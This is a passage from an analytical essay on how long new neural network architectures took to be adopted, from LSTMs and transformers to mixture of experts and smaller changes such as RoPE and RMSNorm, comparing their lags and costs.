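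Translation systems in 2017 mostly worked on one sentence at a time, where this difference matters little. It matters much more for a model that has to follow a page of instructions and examples, as GPT-3 did. The transformer's first success therefore showed only part of its advantage, and the rest became useful as language models took on longer texts.

### Did recurrent networks have scaling laws?

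People debating AI forecasts sometimes claim that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. If so, the transformer would have made it possible for the first time to improve language models predictably by scaling them up, and its adoption would be a poor guide to how long an ordinary change of architecture takes.

The claim is wrong about recurrent models. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that the loss of LSTM language models falls smoothly as a power of the amount of training text. They trained networks with two and four LSTM layers on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection, choosing a suitable model size for each amount. The exponent was about 0.066, so ten times as much text cut the loss by about 14%. The paper appeared six months after the transformer paper but did not test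 transformers.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures lowered the curve without changing its slope, which seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues. But for language, Hestness and colleagues compared only recurrent models. These were LSTMs of different depths and recurrent highway networks, another kind of RNN, and their exponents were nearly identical. This is good evidence that one recurrent design scales much like another, but it doesn't show that a transformer would scale the same way. The exponents in the two papers are also not directly comparable, because one set describes the effect of more data and the other the effect of more computation.

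Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that recurrent networks improved predictably with scale, but achieving the predicted gains was difficult. They warned that some large training runs would take months or years of computation, and that adding processors would not speed them up.

### Work that can't be shared out

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) defines sequential computation as the number of operations that would still have to run one after another on a computer with unlimited processors. An LSTM's chain of these operations grows with every token, while a transformer's grows very little with longer text during training. As parallel processors improve, the length of this chain matters more and the total number of operations matters less.

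Kaplan and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times the computation was to train a larger transformer on larger batches of text, while increasing the number of consecutive training steps by only about 7%. Almost all of the extra computation could therefore be done in parallel.

Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) ran inefficiently on the hardware of the time. *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (2019) reports that they used less than 9% of the arithmetic capacity of a graphics processing unit (GPU) and less than 26% of that of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip made for neural networks. Better software might have raised both figures.

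A compute-equivalent gain counts only the operations a model performs, so it leaves out the time processors waste waiting. The transformer's advantage in time and money was therefore larger than its advantage in operations.

### The same quality for twice the processors

The best evidence on the size of the difference comes from an improved RNN released in April 2018. *The Best of Both Worlds*, by the Google team that built this RNN, scored every architecture by the same rules. The RNN reached 41.00 BLEU on French and 28.49 on German, while the larger transformer reached 40.73 and 27.94.

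Several of the RNN's newer techniques mattered more than the difference between the architectures. The RNN beat the transformer by only 0.27 points on French. It lost about 0.6 points without multi-head attention, a technique borrowed from the transformer that computes several sets of attention weights side by side, and 1.3 points without synchronous training, in which all processors update the model together. Google's older recurrent system had scored 38.95, so training methods and borrowed parts closed the whole gap in quality with the transformer on this test.

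Even the improved RNN took more processor time to train than the larger transformer. It needed slightly fewer operations per sentence pair, 28.1 billion against 31.2 billion, but each GPU processed only 30 pairs a second, against 50 for the transformer. A GPU therefore did about 1.85 times as much useful arithmetic per second on the transformer. The team compensated by training the RNN on 32 GPUs and the transformer on 16. Both took 120 hours on French, so the RNN used twice as much processor time. On German the RNN finished sooner, in 40 hours against 48, but still used two-thirds more processor time.

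A factor of two is much smaller than the gains that Gundlach and colleagues report. Part of the difference must come from the task, since sentences are short and all the translation systems already used attention, which the small LSTMs in the later experiments lacked. A company choosing a translation system in 2018 was comparing the transformer with a much stronger alternative than those plain LSTMs.

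This result suggests why the switch was not instant. On the task that suited it best, the transformer matched or beat the quality of recurrent networks at perhaps half the cost, so a company with a working recurrent system could reasonably take its time to switch.

*The Best of Both Worlds* tested a hybrid of a transformer and an RNN before Google Translate announced one in 2020. The hybrid scored 41.12 when the transformer encoded the source sentence and the RNN generated the translation, and 39.92 when the roles were reversed.

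### Was the transformer lucky in its hardware?

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors at the time were bad at the large matrix multiplications the networks need. Recognition came decades later, only after researchers repurposed GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games and films.

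Researchers did not have to wait for a new chip to train the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues reported record translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs, so other groups could repeat the experiment overnight on equipment they could buy. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. If the transformer had needed its own chip, the first convincing results would probably have come two or three years later, and only if someone had paid to develop the chip.

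Unlike transformers, capsule networks, a design for recognising images that also dates from 2017, were poorly suited to GPUs and TPUs. Hooker recounts that they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance dropped sharply on GPUs and TPUs because their unusual operations did not fit chips built around matrix multiplication.

Google designed its first TPU for the networks then in use, and the transformer happened to suit the chip's matrix arithmetic even better. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) lists the six applications that made up 95% of the chip's work. Two were LSTMs, one of them part of Google's recurrent translation system.

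The transformer seems to have had a real advantage that the hardware then enlarged. If so, it did not win the hardware lottery in the strict sense, which requires that the winning idea not be superior. Counting operations removes most of the effect of idle processors, and transformers were still ahead by a factor of 7.9 in the easier of the small experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also found that transformers predicted the later parts of a text better than recurrent networks of equal size.

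That answer is uncertain because hardware also influences which architectures researchers work on. If LSTMs had trained faster on GPUs, more people would have spent the years after 2017 learning how to scale them, and the measured gap between LSTMs and transformers might now be smaller. Hooker admits it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead the field to neglect other designs that might prove better in the long run.

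### Code and a training method

*The Best of Both Worlds* points out that new architectures come with a "bag of tricks" for training, which papers often document poorly and which others must dig out of released code. Its team found two details of the transformer very important: the exact order of operations within each sub-layer, and an extra normalisation, or rescaling, of the encoder's final output. The team took both from Tensor2Tensor, a public code library to which several of the transformer's inventors contributed. A group without that code might have built a worse transformer and underrated the architecture.

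Released code almost certainly shortened the lag, but nobody has measured by how much. It can't explain why transformers replaced recurrent networks, because the same team also started its recurrent model from public code.

The wait for generative pretraining explains more of the first year. OpenAI's first GPT depended on pretraining far more than on the transformer, and it came within five months of the LSTM work that showed how widely useful pretraining could be. If someone had understood pretraining that well in June 2017, a leading language model built on the transformer might have appeared that year. This is speculation, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that the transformer needed a year of fixes.

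### Budgets that outran the trend

After 2018, money was probably the main constraint. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly 14,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets have doubled roughly every six months since the start of deep learning. At that pace, the increase would have taken almost seven years. Even from the $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations used to train Google's ensemble of recurrent translation systems, it would have taken more than five years.

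The actual interval to GPT-3 was 35 months. OpenAI got there early by raising its spending much faster than the historical rate, which is consistent with the sharp rise in computation that Ho and colleagues sketch for 2018 and 2019. The interval therefore reflects how quickly one laboratory was willing to increase its budget from a low starting point, rather than how long transformers need to mature.

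Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models into the effects of scale and of better algorithms. Between a 2016 LSTM and GPT-3, scale accounted for about 89% and algorithms for about 11%. This division may understate the importance of the architecture, because it assumes that an LSTM could have used the same computation equally well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may have made some of the gains from scale possible. If transformers do improve faster with scale than LSTMs, part of the 89% should be credited to the architecture.

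Evidence that scaling up would improve results also had to accumulate. The Baidu curves of 2017 were encouraging, but they described recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published smooth curves for transformers in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Such curves let a laboratory estimate how well an expensive model will perform before paying to train it. They probably helped OpenAI justify the expense of GPT-3, though the paper does not describe that decision.

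### Caution about products

Google, which invented the transformer, was quick to use it internally. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that transformers made up more than 20% of the work on Google's third-generation TPUs two years after the 2017 paper introducing them, and that the share of RNNs fell. Two years after BERT was published, it alone accounted for more than a quarter of the work on the fourth generation. Google's reluctance to release Meena, the usual explanation for why the company did not launch the first popular chatbot, therefore explains little about the years before 2020.

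Reaching a fifth of the work in two years was fast for a company with many established services, but the move was far from complete. Most of the chips' time still went to other networks, including those that recommend content and recognise images. The same paper notes that a new supercomputer needs at least two years to reach service, and that the mix of networks it has to run can shift a great deal in that time, as it did here.

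Caution therefore slowed companies mainly after GPT-3, when they had the technology for a conversational product but hesitated to release one. OpenAI had also withheld the full GPT-2 out of caution in 2019, but it still announced GPT-3 fifteen months later.

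## How long did other architectures take?

Convolutional networks took 23 years to go from their first notable success to leading image recognition. Residual networks, a later design for the same task, took the lead in the month their inventors described them. The transformer took one year to reach a leading language model and between 16 and 35 months to become dominant, which is towards the quick end of this range.

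Several of these architectures became prominent in fields other than language, so "leading" here means at or near the best in the architecture's own field. The dates when each became dominant are judgements and could be off by a year or so.

### Two designs that waited for data and processors

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcode digits. The network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. By 1998 a larger version, LeNet-5, had shown how well the approach worked on single characters, and banks were using related systems to read millions of cheques a day. But most people working on photographs kept designing visual features by hand.

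That changed in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet followed the same basic plan as LeNet-5 but had about a thousand times as many parameters. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, compared with LeNet-5's 60,000 images of digits, and training took less than a week on two GPUs. It also used newer training techniques, including dropout. A year later, most contestants had switched to convolutional networks.

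Sources disagree on how long even this well-known case took. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* counts 25 years, ending with GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counts 20 years up to 2012 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Counting to 2012 from the neocognitron, a Japanese precursor from 1980, would give 32 years.

The LSTM took a similar time to be adopted. It appeared in 1997, set a record on a standard speech test in 2013, and went into Google's voice search in 2015, 18 years after the first paper but only two after the speech record. Google's translation system began using it in 2016, two years after the LSTM translators of 2014. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* reports that the best published language-modelling results of 2016 also came from stacked LSTMs, which improved greatly with size. The largest took 59 hours to train on 32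 GPUs, which nobody could have done in 1997.

### Two that hardly waited, and one that needed a better recipe

In 2015, residual networks removed a limit on the depth of image networks. Past a certain depth, adding layers had made even the training error worse. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added a shortcut around each block of layers, so that the block computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input and outputs $F(x) + x$. A block that isn't needed can then learn a correction near zero and pass its input along. The team trained a network of 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an ensemble of such networks and published the method that December. Competitors already had the photographs, processors and software, and could add the shortcut in a few lines of code. The transformer, published 18 months later, has the same shortcut around every attention layer.

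Vision transformers were nearly as fast. In October 2020, researchers at Google cut images into small square patches, treated the patches as tokens and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer. It matched or beat the best convolutional networks after pretraining on about 300 million images. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million, it scored a few points below residual networks of similar size, so a group without a huge collection of images could reasonably have dismissed it. Three months after the Google paper, OpenAI used a vision transformer in the best version of CLIP, its model for matching images with text. Vision transformers took perhaps two years to become dominant among the largest vision models, but the timing is unclear because researchers at Meta showed in 2022 that a modernised convolutional network could still keep up.

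Diffusion models, which generate images, took longer. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed adding noise to an image step by step and training a network to reverse the process. The delay that followed wasn't due to a shortage of chips, since GPUs were already plentiful. Many people wanted better image generators, but most of them worked on a rival method, generative adversarial networks. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley trained the network on a simpler objective, predicting the noise in a corrupted image, and got excellent pictures. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 followed in April 2022 and Stable Diffusion in August. By the end of that year, seven years after the first paper and about two after the Berkeley one, diffusion was the usual method for leading image generators.

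Diffusion is a way of training a network and sampling from it, and the network can have various architectures. Diffusion belongs in the comparison only because forecasters tend to count it as a new kind of model.

### Mixture of experts: thirty-two years or six?

Mixture of experts is the most useful case for language models because it is the only large change to the transformer that leading laboratories have clearly adopted. The choice of start date also matters most in this case.

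In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several very simple networks together with a gating network that set how much weight each one got. They tested the system on telling four vowels apart, using two measurements of each sound from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight experts learned the task in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters. All the systems reached the same accuracy, 90% on new speakers, so the mixtures' only advantage was faster training. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, did find better generalisation on many variations of a vowel task. These were tiny experiments, and Jacobs and Hinton had already presented the idea at a summer school in 1988.

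The 1991 design also lacked the property that makes mixture of experts attractive now. In the early systems every expert usually ran on every input, as Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, so computation grew roughly in line with the number of experts. Modern versions run only a few. For a token $x$, the gate gives each of $N$ experts a softmax weight $p_i(x)$ and keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ highest. The layer then computes

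$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Some designs rescale the chosen weights so that they add up to one. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has 384 such experts in each layer and runs eight per token, so it uses about 33 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" made this sparse selection work at scale in January 2017, with the experts between two LSTM layers. A model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than models that used the same computation per word. After the same number of passes through the data, it also narrowly beat the best published LSTM, with 6% of the computation. Despite these results, researchers turned to the transformer, which appeared five months later. Work on sparse experts went "relatively dormant", according to Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) in *A Review of Sparse Expert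 Models in Deep Learning*.

The idea came back in June 2020, when *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) replaced every other feed-forward layer of a translation transformer with experts. (A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, after attention has mixed in information from the others.) The resulting model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. The team's best ordinary transformer had 2.3 billion parameters and took six weeks on the same number of cores, more than ten times as long. Compared with separate models for each language pair, the model with experts improved translation by an average of 13.5 BLEU, and the ordinary transformer improved it by 6.1.

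### Why a better result wasn't enough

Six months after that result, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) still described complexity, communication overhead and unstable training as obstacles to wide use. The communication overhead arises because the experts are spread across many chips, so at every expert layer each token's vector has to travel to the chip that holds its chosen expert and the result has to come back.

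Instability has several sources. One is that the gate tends to pick favourites. An expert that gets more tokens learns faster, so the gate picks it more often, and the others hardly train at all. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average weight the gate gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An even spread of tokens minimises it. If the penalty is too strong, it interferes with learning to predict text, and if it's too weak, the chips with popular experts hold up all the rest.

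Another problem was numerical precision. Training with 16-bit numbers is much faster than with 32-bit ones, but a sparse model trained entirely in 16 bits diverged, meaning that its loss became useless. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer found that doing only the gate's arithmetic in 32 bits made training as stable as 32-bit training and as fast as 16-bit training. They also sent each token to a single expert, although researchers had assumed that a gate needs at least two to learn from. Their largest models reached a given quality about four times as fast as a strong ordinary transformer.

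Problems remained after these fixes. A sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters did well in pretraining but adapted poorly to tests of reasoning. A year later, *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) still listed unstable training and uncertain quality after fine-tuning as the main obstacles.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) also gave good reason to doubt that sparse experts would matter for the largest models. It reports results from training 168 models, with up to 512 experts. Experts helped at every size, but less as the underlying model grew. Extrapolating the trend suggested that the benefit would end at about 900 billion parameters.

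That number refers only to the parameters used for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, so the estimate didn't rule out models like it. The estimate also came from models trained on 130 billion tokens each, and Fedus and colleagues suggested redoing the analysis with more data. In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, 120 times as many. Still, a manager deciding in 2022 how to spend a training budget could have read the paper as a reason to wait.

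### A first use known from a leak

The most likely date for first use is March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI kept the design secret, so anyone tracking adoption through published papers would have missed it. In July, Patel and Wong (2023) published what they had learned about the design in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a paywalled article whose details soon leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists those details as about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which run at a time.

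An earlier or later date is also defensible. Google's GLaM, a sparse model from December 2021, beat GPT-3 with about half the computation per token, though GPT-3 was a year and a half old by then. If the leak was wrong, the date of first use moves to February 2024, when Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mixture of experts.

Mixture-of-experts models took even longer to become dominant. In July 2024 Meta released a Llama 3 model that used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta decided against a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". The model was roughly as good as GPT-4, so an ordinary transformer could still compete seven and a half years after the sparse layer appeared. Meta switched to a mixture of experts nine months later, in April 2025, with Llama 4 Maverick. That model, listed in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters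 per Token*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active.

Early 2025 is the best estimate of when mixture-of-experts models became dominant. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* states that nearly all leading models have used the design since then. NVIDIA sells machines for running such models, so it has an interest in the claim, but other sources partly support it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) confirms that Google's leading models of that year were sparse mixtures of experts, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April 2026 that the three best models with downloadable parameters were too. There is less evidence for other closed models.

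Counted from 1991, mixture of experts took 32 years to reach first use and 34 to reach dominance. Counted from January 2017, it took six and eight years, and counted from GShard, less than three and about four and a half.

The fairest start for mixture of experts is January 2017, for the same reason that June 2017 is the fairest start for the transformer. Gated experts existed for decades before anyone ran thousands of them efficiently, and those decades count as part of the arrival time. Measured from these dates, mixture of experts took six years to reach a leading language model, and the transformer took one. It is surprising that mixture of experts took longer, since a laboratory could add experts and keep the rest of its transformer.

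### The six cases together

The lags in the table are differences between calendar years. Where two start dates are reasonable, the first is the year of the earliest paper, and the second is the year of the design's modern form or its first convincing result in the field.

| Architecture | Start | First use | Dominance | Years to first use | Years to dominance | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
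| Convolutional networks | 1989 or 1998 | 2012 | 2013 | 23 or 14 | 24 or 15 | Labelled photographs and GPUs |
| LSTM | 1997 or 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 18 or 2 | 19 or 3 | Large data sets and GPUs |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | 0 | 1 | No wait: the design was itself a training fix |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 or 2017 | 2023 | 2025 | 32 or 6 | 34 or 8 | Sparse selection, stable training, demonstrations at scale |
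| Diffusion models | 2015 or 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | 7 or 2 | 7 or 2 | A simpler training objective |
| Vision transformers | 2020 | 2020 | about 2022 | 0 | about 2 | No wait: transformers and large image collections existed |

Architectures may not divide simply into those that wait decades for powerful enough computers and those that spread at once because the need and the hardware already exist. If they did, a successor to the transformer should spread at once, since today's laboratories have the hardware.

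The split into two groups comes mostly from the choice of start date. With the earliest dates, the lags to first use are 0, 0, 7, 18, 23 and 32 years, and the split looks plausible, though diffusion falls between the groups. With the later dates, the lags are 0, 0, 2, 2, 6 and 14 years, with no obvious place to divide them. The median falls from 12.5 years to 2.

Hardware doesn't explain these delays very well. Diffusion models went largely unused for five years while suitable GPUs got cheaper every year. Mixture of experts had a striking result in 2017, and the machines to repeat it at enormous scale existed by 2020, yet the first leading language model to use it probably came in 2023. Researchers first had to work out how to train both architectures well, and for mixture of experts, a laboratory also had to risk an expensive training run.

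The longest delays are also weaker evidence than they seem. Convolutional networks and LSTMs both needed GPUs and large data sets, which became available to everyone at about the same time, so their delays are closer to one observation than two. Both resources are available now, so a forecaster who expects the next architecture to take 20 years needs to name something comparable that is missing today.

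The time from first use to dominance hardly varies in the table. It was about two years or less in all six cases, and it does not depend on the choice of start date. The transformer fits this pattern too. The likely reason is that a leading model built on a new design shows that the design works at scale, which rivals would otherwise have to pay to find out. I put less weight on this pattern because all six cases were chosen for having become dominant.

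### Architectures that never got there

A convolutional translation system from Facebook held the best scores for about five weeks in 2017, until the transformer beat it. Its architecture reached first use but never became dominant. The table omits it only because few people remember it, and including it would break the two-year pattern.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced a working version of capsule networks in October 2017, four months after the transformer paper. In a capsule network, small groups of neurons represent an object's parts and their positions, and each part's output goes to the larger object it fits best. The design recognized handwritten digits very well, including overlapping ones, but it ran badly on GPUs and never had the best results on large collections of photographs. It has still not reached leading models, so it is a censored case with a lag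 of at least nine years.

In October 2014, Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind described the neural Turing machine, a network joined to a separate memory that it learns to read and write. The machines learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples alone, and a more elaborate version appeared in *Nature* two years later. They retrieved items from memory by comparing vectors, much as attention does. But other researchers found them hard to train, and the transformer soon offered an easier way to look up earlier material. Twelve years after they were first described, no leading model uses one.

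Some mixture-of-experts methods also failed to replace an older one. Researchers tried having the experts choose the tokens, or assigning a whole batch of tokens to experts at once, and both methods guarantee an even spread of tokens across the experts. But a chatbot writes one token at a time and can't use tokens it hasn't written yet. Li says this is why leading models kept the older method, in which each token chooses its experts.

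Leaving such cases out raises a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a promising new architecture will reach first use within six years. Counting from the later start dates, five of the six designs in the table did so, or 83%. If another 24 designs had looked equally promising when they appeared but were never used, the chance would drop to five in thirty, or 17%. The figure of 24 is invented, because there is no agreed list of architectures that once looked promising, but a realistic number could easily be larger.

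The table can still help with the narrower question of how long an architecture takes if it eventually succeeds, but even there it is biased. A design from 2015 has had only eleven years by 2026, so if it needs twenty, it is still listed as a failure. As a group, recent successes therefore look faster now than they will once the slower designs have succeeded.

An essay on Edge takes six celebrated advances between 1994 and 2015 and finds an average of 18 years from the key algorithm to the advance, but less than three from the key data set. It suggests that data, rather than algorithms, may have been the limiting factor. AlexNet's history supports that to some extent. But the list can mislead because it includes only successes and so omits data sets that led to nothing. The data sets were also updated, which makes them look newer than they are. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, for instance,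 is given a data lag of one year because IBM used a recent copy of Wikipedia and similar sources, and an algorithm lag of 20 years because it used a form of mixture of experts.

Brooks's rule is that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration. This fits convolutional networks and the LSTM, but residual networks and vision transformers took far less time.

These failures may not be permanent. A list of abandoned architectures written in 2016 might well have included mixture of experts, which was then 25 years old and had not yet had a large-scale success in deep learning. Astral Codex Ten expects that if progress with current models stalls, laboratories will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have. Mixture of experts is the best example of an older design being revived in this way, but it took almost three years to get from GShard to GPT-4.

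## How quickly are smaller design changes taken up?

Laboratories have adopted smaller changes to the transformer after delays ranging from zero to more than three years. Six such changes appear in Meta's Llama models or in those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their median lag is 14 months to the first Llama or DeepSeek model that used the change, and four months to the first large model from any developer. All six keep attention, so they show how fast a laboratory can adopt a proven idea, but replacing the transformer would involve more than that.

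### A catalogue from two model families

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better training methods. Barnett read the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they build on, and listed 36 pretraining innovations the developers had used. Barnett then found the paper that introduced each innovation and, where possible, added up the computation used in that paper's experiments. Eight of the 36 concern architecture, including the transformer itself. Most of the others concern data, training methods or efficient use of chips.

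The catalogue includes only innovations that developers used, which excludes papers that many people cited but nobody built on. But it has gaps that matter for measuring lags. It leaves out closed models, which may have used an idea years before an open one did. It also leaves out failed ideas, so adoption looks more certain than it was. Finally, it omits most later work that tested an idea at larger scale, so each date marks the first paper, which may have come well before the evidence was convincing.

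### Six replaceable parts

RMSNorm divides each number in a vector by the root mean square of all the numbers in it, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$, which keeps them from growing or shrinking too far. The method it replaced also subtracts the average first, which takes extra time.

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layer, which now computes

$$\left(\text{Swish}(xW) \odot xV\right)U$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, so one transformed copy of the input acts as a gate on another. Swish is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values. The layer needs three matrices instead of the original two, so Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) made it two-thirds as wide in *LLaMA* to keep the number of parameters the same.

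Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives attention the order of the tokens. It treats pairs of numbers in each query and key as points in a plane and rotates them by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, written as complex numbers,

$$\left(q e^{im\theta}\right)\overline{\left(k e^{in\theta}\right)} = q\bar{k}\, e^{i(m-n)\theta}$$

so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text.

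Grouped-query attention lets several sets of queries share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of the full keys and values. DeepSeekMoE is a mixture-of-experts design with many small experts, plus a few that run on every token.

| Change | Published | First Llama or DeepSeek model | Months | First large model found | Months |
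|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 40 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 36 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| RoPE | February 2021 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 24 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 4 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 |
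| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |

### How far the answer moves

The lags to the first Llama model mostly reflect when Meta released it, in February 2023. By the same measure, the transformer's lag is 68 months, although the first GPT used it after 12. But some of the delay was due to slow adoption, since Meta's OPT, a 2022 model built to match GPT-3, used none of the three older parts.

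The other column depends on what counts as a large model. GPT-J, from the open research group EleutherAI, had 6 billion parameters. In the test results on its Hugging Face page, it performed roughly as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size, which left it far behind the best model of its day. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was a leading model, and it used RoPE 14 months after RoPE was published. Using PaLM instead of GPT-J raises the median from four months to nine.

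RMSNorm's lag is harder to determine. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, but its model card dates the model to December 2020. The lag is 26 months by the first date and 14 by the second, and outsiders learned of the choice a year late. Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 came out in the same month as the RMSNorm paper and normalised its vectors in essentially the same way, so the lag is zero if T5 counts.

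SwiGLU has a similar complication, because the paper that proposed it also proposed a close relative, GEGLU, which Google used in the 13-billion-parameter mT5 eight months later. If we count T5, mT5 and GPT-J, no lag in the second column is longer than eight months. Choosing an earlier starting point can also make a lag longer. Grouped-query attention modifies a 2019 design in which all the queries share a single set of keys and values, and counting from that design increases the lag from two months to 44.

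### Inventors who are also users

Multi-head latent attention has a lag of zero because DeepSeek first described it in the report on the model that used it. DeepSeek had tested the method before publishing it, so the publication date can't be used to measure how long the work took. Moonshot, a rival, used the method in Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek's report.

The lag can even be negative. Slowing RoPE's rotations makes it work better on long texts. Barnett dates this adjustment to a Meta paper of September 2023, but Meta had already included it in Code Llama, released that August.

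Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Barnett warns that developers cite their own work more readily, so the true share may be lower. Developers can also adopt outside ideas quickly. Meta used grouped-query attention two months after Google researchers proposed it. Meta researchers published a way of training models to predict several tokens at once in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 used a version of it eight months later.

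The catalogue can't establish that adoption has sped up, even though the three older parts in the table took years to reach these models and the three newer ones took months. It ends with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, so an idea from January 2024 could be included only if DeepSeek adopted it within 11 months, while RMSNorm had about five years to be adopted.

### Why a single part is easier to adopt

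A laboratory can test one part of a model by changing a few lines of code, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. For example, Su (2021) introduced the position method RoPE on a Chinese-language blog on 3 February. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* reports that by 20 April the group had added it to four code libraries and tested it at two model sizes. Compared with GPT-3's position method, RoPE lowered perplexity from 16.59 to 15.78 in models of 125 million parameters and from 9.39 to 8.78 in models of about 1.4 billion, and it made the models only 1–3% slower. If the tests had gone badly, EleutherAI could have restored the old method and lost only a few weeks. RoPE worked well enough in GPT-J that the group kept it in its next model, described in *GPT NeoX 20B*.

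A whole new architecture is harder to test than a smaller design change. The learning rate, the code that divides work between chips and the software that serves users may all need to change with it, and any of these could cause a poor result.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds another reason. One test is enough to measure a constant gain, but a gain that varies with scale needs tests at many scales, and the largest are expensive. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues classify most of the smaller changes they tested as constant gains. They attribute 91% of total gains, extrapolated to a large training budget, to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as scale grows. However, nobody knows beforehand whether a change's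 gain will be constant or vary with scale.

SwiGLU took 26 months to reach PaLM, more than twice as long as the transformer took to reach the first GPT, even though a single part should spread faster than an architecture, other things being equal. The delay was probably because the gain was small. A team about to spend millions of dollars on one training run has little reason to risk it for an improvement of a few percent, especially when most published improvements disappoint. EleutherAI remarked that very few of the many proposed changes to the transformer work well across different code and tasks.

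Once a part has been shown to work, copying it takes almost no effort. By 2024, three years after Su's post, *TinyLlama* described RoPE as widely adopted. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) lists RMSNorm, RoPE, grouped-query attention and gated feed-forward layers as standard ways to modernise a GPT-2-style model.

### The rising cost of a convincing experiment

Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no computation. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, while those for multi-head latent attention took about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$, or 3,900 times as many. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't account for the growth.

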